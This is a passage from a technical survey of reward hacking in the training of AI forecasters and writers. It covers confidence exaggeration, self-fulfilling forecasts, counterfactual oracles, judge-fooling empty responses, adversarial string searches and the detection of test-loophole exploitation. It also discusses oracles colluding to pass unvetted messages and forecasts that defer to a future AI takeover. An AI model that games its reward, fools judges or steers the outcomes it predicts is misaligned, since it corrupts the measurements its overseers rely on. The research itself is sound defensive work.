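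A frozen scorer can't learn to exaggerate its confidence, but a writer's text can make its predictions sharper. In Ranard's toy example, the scorer copied an exact forecast with about 99% confidence per token. If the true odds between two symbols are 75 to 25 and the scorer already predicts those odds, its expected score is −0.562. If the writer states the more likely symbol as fact and the scorer moves to 99%, the capped score improves to −0.508. Without the cap, it would fall to −1.16. A writer in training could therefore learn to state its best guess as fact, even when an honest note would mention both possibilities.

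This follows from the formula, and no one has observed a model exploiting it. Ranard's equation task requires a single continuation, so the writer must commit to one guess and has no natural place to express doubt. The incentive would do more damage if people also relied on the forecasts to judge how sure the writer was, as they might with notes on how a passage of prose will continue.

The two smooth formulas that Ranard tried in place of the floor also reward exaggeration. If ℓ is the ordinary log loss, the best report for an event with a 10% chance is about 0.2% when the loss is √ℓ, and about 2.3% when it is ln(1 + ℓ). A developer who wants a capped loss that still rewards honest reports could apply the Brier score to the scorer's whole distribution over possible next tokens. The loss on any one token would then be at most 2, but computing it requires the scorer's probability for every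 token in its vocabulary, whereas clipLL₂ needs only the probability of the token that occurred.

### Losses that weaken learning

A score also affects how much a model learns, apart from what it reports. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper that had no peer review before its release, studied this in image classifiers. Missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is much worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often make the training loss asymmetric. The researchers trained one set of networks with errors on pneumonia cases weighted 99 to 1. They trained another set with the ordinary log loss and adjusted its probabilities afterwards. If q is the estimated chance of pneumonia against a single alternative, the adjusted figure is

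99q / (99q + 1 − q)

They then judged both sets by the weighted loss, which the first set had trained on. The second set did better at every stage of training and in every run, with an average loss of 0.749 compared with 0.805 for the first. In a test on small photographs, with the extra weight given to cats, the second set's loss was 0.024 compared with 0.033. For one of the other chest conditions, the difference was only about 1%, and for two of them the final classifications were no better.

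Their explanation is that failing to distinguish between moderate probabilities barely increases the weighted loss, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the difference. By the formula, the best report is already 0.96 when the true chance is 20%, and it rises only to 0.99 when the true chance is 50%. The theory also implies stronger incentives at extreme probabilities, so weighting might help where the basic distinctions are very easy. The adjustment is essential, since without it the ordinary networks did worse than the weighted ones.

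These classifiers learned from labelled images, and the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning on text. It is still a reason to be cautious about building a user's preferences into a confidence reward. Tan and colleagues, for example, designed a range of proper rules that differ in whether they punish overconfidence or underconfidence more, and found that the trained models tended to lean toward the error their rule punished less. A developer who wants cautious reports could instead train with a symmetrical rule and lower the confidences afterwards.

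A cap weakens learning more directly, because improvements below the floor don't increase the reward. When Ranard fine-tuned scorers for his test on longer prose, he added a small penalty based on the uncapped loss so that training would still raise the probabilities of tokens below the floor. A writer rewarded through clipLL₂ alone would not get this training signal.

### Training on real forecasting questions

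In forecasting, someone else usually sets the question. A model asked for the probability that a named candidate will win an election can't improve its score by choosing an easier event, so the Brier score alone is safe in that respect. It would no longer be safe if the model could choose which questions to answer or write its own.

The known difficulties have other sources, including the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions from the same period can reveal one another's answers. A model that has just learned who won an election can infer who won the primaries before it. Training would then reward the model for remembering results, raising its score without improving its forecasting.

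Putting the training questions in date order stops a later result from revealing an earlier one. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 forecasting questions, then added 100,000 automatically generated ones and arranged the whole set by date. They tested every version on the same 1,265 held-out questions. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, however, date order doesn't reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead, because the model keeps receiving new results as it trains.

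The same group removed a step from the usual training method, which compares several attempts at one question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Damani and colleagues adopted the change. The division gives a question on which the forecasts barely differ as much weight as one on which some forecasts are badly wrong. Without it, large errors keep their full weight, which may help a model correct extreme overconfidence.

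Forecasts about the distant future raise a further concern, because the developers may no longer control the model's reward when the outcome is known. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* considers a model estimating the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI systems. If the model expects those systems to control its reward afterwards, it may report whatever they would reward instead of its real estimate. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, since the model no longer expects anyone to apply it. This argument is about future systems and isn't based on an observed case. Redwood Research suggests relying mainly on questions that will be settled well before any such takeover.

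## Predictions that change what is predicted

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, though most work on scoring rules takes it for granted. The assumption can fail once people act on a forecast. Copying, priming and encoding all raise the score through the scorer, but a predictor whose output reaches the outside world can also raise it by making the target easier to predict.

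Researchers call a prediction performative if making it can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s and credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the machine-learning version in 2020. Publishing a prediction can make it come true or make it wrong. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a forecast of the fastest driving route becomes wrong because so many drivers follow it.

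A model's output can change a future target when something responds to the output before the target is settled. Ranard's writers could not influence their targets this way because the papers already existed, as did the novels in Gurung and Lapata's work.

### A forecast with two accurate values

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank. If the estimate is below 50%, or the paper prints nothing, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 20%. If the estimate is 50% or higher, many people hurry to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Estimates of 20% and 95% are therefore both accurate, and every other estimate is wrong.

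An accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.16 when the probability of a run is 20% and −0.0475 when it is 95%. A model trained on this score does better by forecasting the run and so causing it, and it would still be perfectly calibrated.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. It also shows that such predictions are often undesirable, so accuracy is a poor safeguard.

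### Three ways to influence the target

An output can shape the model's later targets even if no one reads it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor states the chance of an upward move, and any figure it gives from 25% to 75% becomes the actual chance. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 75% gets about −0.19 on average and a forecast of 50% gets −0.25, so the predictor does better at every step by pushing the number in one direction. If the reward adds up over many steps and some positions make later moves easier to predict, training can also favour steering the number towards them.

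When people read the output, its influence depends on how they react. Redwood Research imagines several AI laboratories that consult a forecast of whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up, each laboratory decides that it can't slow down alone, and the forecast comes true.

Free text gives a predictor much more room to influence events than a bare number does. A forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, but a paragraph can tell depositors which bank is in danger and when to withdraw. If that advice raised the chance of a run from 95% to 99%, an accurate forecast would score about −0.01 instead of −0.0475. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that a system rewarded for answers that come true may phrase them to make them come true. People who ask about future risks usually want a warning that prevents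 what it predicts, but a reward for accuracy penalises such a warning when it succeeds.

### When a predictor only predicts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers how people could use powerful predictive models safely. It relies on the assumption that a model chooses each output only because it is the best prediction, not because of its effects. Training on existing text fits this assumption fairly well, since nothing the model writes can change that text.

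Several ordinary training decisions can reward a predictor for influencing the events it forecasts. Developers might reward total accuracy over a series of forecasts, so that an early forecast earns more if it makes later events predictable. They might publish forecasts and then train on the results. Even without further training, they might keep whichever saved version of a model makes the smallest errors in use, which could favor a version whose forecasts of bank runs caused them. Bengio and colleagues say this kind of selection would create pressure to steer the world.

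The assumption also doesn't settle which forecast a model will give when the forecast affects the outcome. In the bank example, 20% and 95% are both correct predictions, so a model that only predicts could give either.

### What a better scoring rule can do

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster that accounts for its report's effect on the event it predicts. Let f(p) be the forecaster's belief about the event after it reports p. The report is honest if p = f(p), that is, if p is a fixed point of f.

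Their theorems show that the highest-scoring report is usually not honest. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, even when there is only one fixed point, some other report can score higher. If f varies randomly in a sufficiently smooth and unrestricted way, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability.

The reason is that accurate forecasts near 50% score badly, so the forecaster gains by moving the event away from 50%, and it exaggerates its report to do so. Suppose the only honest report is 70%, and each extra point in the report raises the true chance by α = 0.2 points. Under the Brier score, the best report satisfies

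p − f(p) = α(p − ½)

The solution is to report about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. This improves the expected score only from −0.210 to −0.207, but gives readers a figure more than five points too high.

A predictor can also exaggerate and choose between fixed points at the same time. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank run whose probability changes smoothly with the forecast, and the only honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. By their formula, reporting 100% makes the true probability 94.6%. That report has an expected Brier score of −0.054, compared with −0.09 for an honest 10% or 90%, and no other report scores higher.

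For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as a designer likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. They also prove that any rule with this guarantee must penalise some errors far more than others. If a change in the forecast can shift the outcome's probability by the same amount, and the designer tolerates an error of 0.01, their rule penalises a small misreport near two-thirds over 100,000 times as heavily as one near one-half. A model trained on it might learn little about probabilities near one-half. If there are several fixed points, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest.

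With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A hidden sentence has vastly more than three possible values, so designers can't rely on this repair for likelihood scores. Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated, without training a model, what a perfect score-maximiser would report under the Brier score in 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10. Chan (2022) had also found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a two-outcome model with audits.

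Another approach is to keep the rule but change how training uses it. The developer treats the probabilities produced by the last forecast as fixed, trains the model to match them, and repeats. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of procedure leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. But when more than one forecast would be honest, the starting point determines which one the model reaches. In their bank example, a model that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Training no longer favours the bank run, but it can still end there, depending on where the model starts.

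### Scoring only what nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the incentive by separating the answers people read from the answers that earn a reward. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle has the reward

R = I_E × S(F, o)

F is the quantity the oracle has to predict, o is its answer and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E is 1 if the system hides the answer from everyone, which it does at random with a small probability, and 0 otherwise. When the system hides the answer, an automatic process waits for the outcome and calculates the reward. When people read the answer, the reward is 0 whatever the outcome.

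The best answer is therefore the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer, which is 20% in the newspaper example. This follows mathematically from the reward, as long as the oracle maximises that reward and can't manipulate the automatic process.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company earned 7.8. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The experiment confirms that the method teaches a model to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. It doesn't test the safety claim, because this network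 had no means of manipulating anyone.

Describing the world in which nobody reads the prediction is often right for a warning, since people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but wrong for a company planning around a forecast that everyone has seen. The method also requires questions whose answers a program can check, and people must sometimes go without an answer. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions provide only 100 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which hidden answers occur only in the world model that the system plans with.

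A developer could use a likelihood score to check forecasts in text automatically. They would keep the forecast hidden until the real text appeared, then give both to a frozen scorer. Hiding the forecast would remove the reward for influencing the text, but the predictor could still be rewarded for priming the scorer.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list that they believe is safe. Its reward covers only the current question, so it has no reason to spread a harmful message over several answers. To ask which share will do best next week, for example, they would supply a list L of companies and reward the answer o with

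R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The top company earns 1 and the bottom one earns 0.

A short list of allowed answers makes elaborate persuasion difficult, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Choosing between "20%" and "95%" takes one bit, which is enough to start a bank run. Naming a company could raise its share price in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. They warn most strongly against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

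Combining answers can also undo the restriction. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. If they can't check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the two oracles could cooperate on a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe. This is an argument about very capable systems, and Armstrong and O'Rourke report no experiment testing it.

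### Training only on the past

Bengio and colleagues propose letting people read forecasts freely while keeping the effects of those forecasts out of training. Their system, the Scientist AI, contains a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. It learns from a fixed set of records that separates facts, such as measurements, from people's claims. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and those records.

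The required training is called consequence-invariant, which means that no reward, weight update or choice between saved versions may depend on what happens, or what anyone predicts will happen, when people use the answers. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records to explain. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

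In the example of the moving number, a predictor that fully meets Bengio and colleagues' formal condition can't drive the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still hold the number near zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require only the training process and its objective to meet the condition, since an imperfect predictor will usually break it through uneven errors.

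A separate program, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a value q that remains the Predictor's estimate when the Predictor takes its publication into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Q is the Predictor's probability for statement y in context x, and "do" means that the program sets the published value. In the newspaper example, both 20% and 95% qualify, so the Scaffold has to choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect. If the rule is to pick the value with the lower risk of harm, it would publish 20%. If no value qualifies, the Scaffold can choose the one that comes closest to qualifying. A guardrail also withholds any answer whose release would raise the estimated risk of a specified harm too much.

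The main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would substantially raise the risk of that harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss when untrained predictors are grouped by their training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors at any level. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

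The proof takes a few lines, and the result depends on the two quantities being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes about safety, and that C_bad is small because training contains no signal that points towards those mistakes. They acknowledge that neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. A search that found many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

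Their illustration is a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each. If 1% of predictors make each necessary mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. They say the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure deserves little weight. A network uses the same parameters for every answer, so one learned tendency to underestimate a type of harm could produce thousands of these mistakes.

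Bengio and colleagues argue separately for the Predictor's accuracy, assuming that it has enough data and computation and that it interprets statements as people intend them. They specify what the system for labelling facts and claims must do but don't provide an algorithm for it. They report no experiments with a trained Predictor.

They also say that the safety argument doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, hostile prompts, or interactions between several Predictors. The argument measures danger by the posterior, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the records don't reveal, or against someone who designs the prior or the data to cause harm. They claim only a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge. The argument also excludes agents built around the Predictor. This matters for auxiliary outputs because the Predictor returns probabilities,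 and a system that also wrote persuasive advice would need its own safety case.

### Rewarding a forecast of the next forecast

Training on fixed past data can't directly reward a model for forecasting an event that is still months away. Redwood Research's recursive forecasting is meant for models that optimize only for rewards they will receive soon. Such a model might give an answer to a distant question that only looks impressive, because nobody can check it in time to affect the model's reward.

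To forecast an election on 7 November, the developers would ask the model on 7 August what it will predict on 7 September about the forecast it will make on 7 October. In September, they would ask what it will forecast in October, and use the reply to reward the August answer. In October, they would ask who will win, and use that reply to reward the September answer. The election result would then determine the reward for the October answer.

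The first two targets are the model's own later outputs, so the scheme could reward agreement instead of accuracy. If every forecast repeated the previous one, the August and September forecasts would both receive the maximum reward. Only the October target, the election result, prevents this. A model that maximizes only its October reward does best by forecasting the result instead of repeating the earlier figure, and the earlier forecasts then have to predict that October forecast.

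A shared bias can still build up along the chain. Suppose the true chance is 50%, and each forecast is five points too optimistic about the value it predicts. October's forecast is then 55%, September's is 60% and August's is 65%. Redwood Research expects training to correct this, because each step produces an error that the developers can measure and penalise. With a log score, the bias could grow exponentially instead of by equal amounts.

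If a published forecast changes how people vote, the election result can't correct it, because the forecast helped to produce that result. Every step in the chain can then agree with the next and with the final result. Redwood Research recommends the method mainly for questions whose answers the forecast doesn't substantially affect. It mentions two possible fixes from *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Developers could ask about a world without such forecasters, or build models that ignore how their predictions affect other agents' behaviour. Redwood Research says that both have their own problems and would need changes to work here.

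The problem gets worse if the model also acts in the world between forecasts, because it could then work towards the result it had predicted. Redwood Research also considers whether a model might cooperate with its later versions to make rewards easier to earn. It thinks this would be hard just by answering the same question repeatedly, but easier if the forecasts had a lot of influence. The case for recursive forecasting is an argument about incentives, and Redwood Research reports no test of it.

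## Defences in the scorer and in the training

Many defences against reward hacking block only one method. Hiding a forecast until the outcome is known removes the reward for influencing events, and paraphrasing a note can disrupt a code hidden in its wording, but neither stops a writer from copying source text. Developers can also choose the scorer more carefully and limit how far training optimises against it, which can help against several methods.

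### Freezing the scorer

A frozen scorer can't learn an arbitrary code, so a writer gains nothing by inventing one. Freezing the scorer also takes less compute, since developers have only one model to train.

However, a frozen scorer responds too strongly to some wordings, and this doesn't change during training. Training the writer is in effect a long search for those wordings. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, for example, the summarising model learned to exploit tone.

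Updating the scorer can remove a weakness once the writer has found it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a method that trains its reward model on the agent's current behaviour, so that it learns to judge what it receives. The survey still lists keeping a judge reliable under long optimisation as an open problem. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a scorer and a writer that adapt together often stabilise blind spots instead of removing them.

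The risk depends on what the scorer learns from. A judge that answers "correct" or "incorrect" can train on examples of the writer's tricks labelled "incorrect". A likelihood scorer has no such label, so training it on the writer's notes could teach it any code they contain. It is safer to freeze the likelihood scorer during each run and retrain it between runs on text the writer did not help produce. This takes more computation, and each new version will have its own weaknesses.

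### How learned scorers fail under optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises against a fixed, learned scorer. Their scorers were reward models, which learn to score any answer by training on comparisons between pairs of answers. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people to make 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on these. They optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

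The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Choosing the best of n samples: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The second curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. More comparisons and larger reward models improved the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the first curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not solve the problem.

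A likelihood scorer is different because its score comes from comparing its predictions with real text instead of from a judgement of quality. But its response to the writer's text is still learned and imperfect, so the real value of the forecasts could also peak while the score keeps rising. A developer can't use Gao and colleagues' curves to locate that peak.

Model judges can fail on much simpler text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. The model being trained ended up writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Thought process:", and the judge consistently accepted them. The researchers then tested many judges with ten nearly empty responses, including a single blank space, on five sets of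 questions.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues' own judge, scored 0.90. They trained it on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled incorrect. This repair took little effort and also worked on phrases outside the training set, but the test covered only short, empty responses, so a writer could still find a different kind of weakness.

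### Using several scorers

Adding scorers helps if they have different weaknesses, but it matters how the developer combines their lifts. Suppose one string gets lifts of 0.9, 0 and 0 from three scorers, while an honest forecast gets 0.25 from each. The string gets a higher reward than the forecast if the developer averages the lifts (0.30 against 0.25), but a lower one if the developer uses the lowest lift (0 against 0.25). However, using the lowest lift means one weak scorer can block a good forecast that it can't use. Each additional scorer also adds computation to every training step.

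Models that learned from similar text often share weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator but, as with a single evaluator, it kept rising late in training while accuracy on school mathematics fell. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. It compared groups of models that differ only in their final training with groups that also differ in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text. Models with the same pretraining share the representations it produced, so a group of them can't reveal uncertainty about those representations.

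It is therefore sensible to choose scorers from different developers and to avoid the writer's own model family, whose associations the writer probably shares. But *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. In the paper's own experiments, a doubt that the judges shared became a refusal in the trained model, and using a jury of judges didn't prevent this.

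Asking the same judge several times is an even weaker defence. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of empty responses on one question set from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance on school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Not every imperfect scorer leads to hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model against several deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every output. Errors that kept the outputs in the right order did no harm, and one of the harmless checkers was a model judge. This fits the theory of Skalse and colleagues, in which the danger comes from reversed rankings.

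Using several scorers protects mainly against strings that exploit one model's peculiar responses. It would not prevent context copying, even if the scorers had no weaknesses in common, because copied source text can help any competent reader predict the target.

### Holding one scorer out of training

A scorer not used in the reward can measure how much of the gain is specific to the training scorer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A judge model set the reward by checking each answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Three stronger models from different developers repeated the check without affecting the reward.

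At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three outside models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A better training judge therefore prevented much of the exploitation, but it was considerably more expensive to run.

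A held-out scorer that uses the same criteria can miss a fault in those criteria. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate.

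Two scorers that both calculate likelihood lift have the same limitation, so developers also need a different kind of measure, such as whether a reader can identify the right outcome from the forecast. This held-out measure gradually loses its independence if developers keep using it to choose between models, because they are also selecting models that exploit its weaknesses.

### Limiting the optimisation

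*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives the standard formula for the policy that best balances the reward r against a KL penalty of strength β:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, x is the prompt and y is the output. If two outputs earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model. So if the starting model rarely writes coded forecasts, a plain forecast remains more likely than a coded one that earns the same reward.

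The protection can disappear quickly when the shortcut earns more. Suppose the starting model writes a trick string once in a million outputs, and the string earns 0.2 more than the model's ordinary forecasts. The best policy uses the string about 2% of the time with β = 0.02, and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.01. A developer who doesn't know how much the best shortcut earns can't calculate a safe β in advance, and a very large β also prevents useful learning.

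Real training may not reach this optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* studies models whose weights are shared across prompts, often with little or no KL penalty. Hacking rose more when a trick worked on more prompts, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed this effect. This makes general priming phrases a concern for likelihood lift, since they can earn a reward on almost every target.

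Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as early stopping. For a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the large reward model's score. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early takes no extra work, but the developer needs to know when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training judge's score was at or near its highest at the end of training, even where the outside panel's score had peaked earlier. They found a signal that was easier to obtain than the panel's score. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. Its trend correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to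 0.97 within each run, and its best point came within 100 training steps of the panel's. A developer of a forecasting model could try this with written instructions for a good forecast, but would first have to check that the gap still tracks quality.

More data for the scorer allows more optimisation, though the returns are small. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

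√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks doing harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.9 to 12.6, so the ceiling rises by only about 35%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but it concerns learned preferences, and a likelihood scorer has no equivalent of M that a developer could simply insert.

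Developers can also select the best of a few samples instead of using reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of n samples can't make any output more than n times as probable as before. With 16 samples, a string that had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing would appear at most 16 times in a million. The KL divergence is also small, at log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples.

Selection requires n times as much writing, and nobody can calculate a forecast's likelihood lift until its target is known. Developers could select forecasts of past texts and fine-tune the writer on them, but repeating this many times would be another form of training on the score, and the limit would no longer hold.

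### Searching for high-scoring strings before training

Developers can look for a scorer's weaknesses before a writer finds them. For likelihood lift, they could search for one fixed string that raises the average score on half of the targets, then test it on the other half. The string's lift on the second half shows how much a writer could gain from priming alone.

The search should concentrate on text that a writer might plausibly produce. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) points out that some attack methods find gibberish that no model in training would sample. Its method instead searches short continuations to which the judge assigns high probability. The strings it found had false acceptance rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. A set of ten hand-picked strings reached 54% to 72%.

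Training may not find a string even if the scorer would accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts a pattern by the rate at which the starting model writes it. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one written 0.3% of the time and accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7.

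They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven judges. In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the pattern with the highest product spread first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern to spread in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few other responses earned a reward, so each successful trick had a larger effect on training. This suggests that a forecaster is most likely to learn shortcuts on targets it can't predict.

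Blocking a known string may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated two of the earlier runs, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. The experiment was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers first had to train the model to write such patterns more often. The original model wrote them just 19 times in 174,760 responses, and control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A search can rule out particular weaknesses, but not the possibility that a larger model or a longer run will find others.

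### Forecasting hacking from what the model knows

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) claim that developers can get a warning before hacking becomes common by looking at what a model has learned about its own reward. They call this knowledge PRIME.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that compared as equal to any answer. A complete set of tests measured real success. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what made that possible. Two judge models graded the replies from 0 to 5, and the PRIME score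 was the share of solutions for which all three replies got at least 4.

The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before hacks made up a quarter of the model's solutions in two successive evaluations. It also helped predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate could alone. Checkpoints with less than 5% hacking but a high score averaged 37% hacking 20 steps later, while those with 15% to 30% hacking but a low score averaged 25%.

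The researchers also changed the reward partway through training. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model began exploiting the third. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.7. After they restored the flawed reward, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had first taken 164 steps to reach that level. Removing the directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to PRIME lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected ordinary coding accuracy. This is evidence that the knowledge contributes to hacking, although Beigi and colleagues don't claim it is the only cause.

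The paper forecasts frequent hacking rather than the first hack, and in one of its examples the model uses a loophole at step 40. The 0.35 threshold describes curves the researchers had already measured, although they say nearby thresholds give the same order. The comparison of hacking rates used 200 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints from one run are similar, so they aren't independent tests.

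This method would be harder to use on auxiliary outputs. The fixed test set requires examples of hacks, and a developer with a new objective may not know what the hacks look like. The questions also rely on the model being able to describe how its output earns the reward. A writer could learn a priming phrase because training reinforced it, without being able to explain why it works. Beigi and colleagues trained only on code with known loopholes, so the score is best treated as an additional warning where developers have examples of hacks, and a low score would not show that an objective is safe.

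### An audit for a new objective

Suppose a railway company wants a model to read maintenance logs after a breakdown and write a note of up to 60 words about the likely cause. A frozen scorer reads the note and a one-page summary of the breakdown. The reward is how much the note raises the likelihood the scorer assigns to the section of the investigators' final report that explains the cause. The figures in this example are invented.

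**The developers should write down what the notes are for and what they should contain before seeing any scores.** This gives them a standard for judging the notes later. Mechanics will read each note to decide what to inspect first, so it should name a part and a fault in words they understand, and mention a second cause if one is almost as likely.

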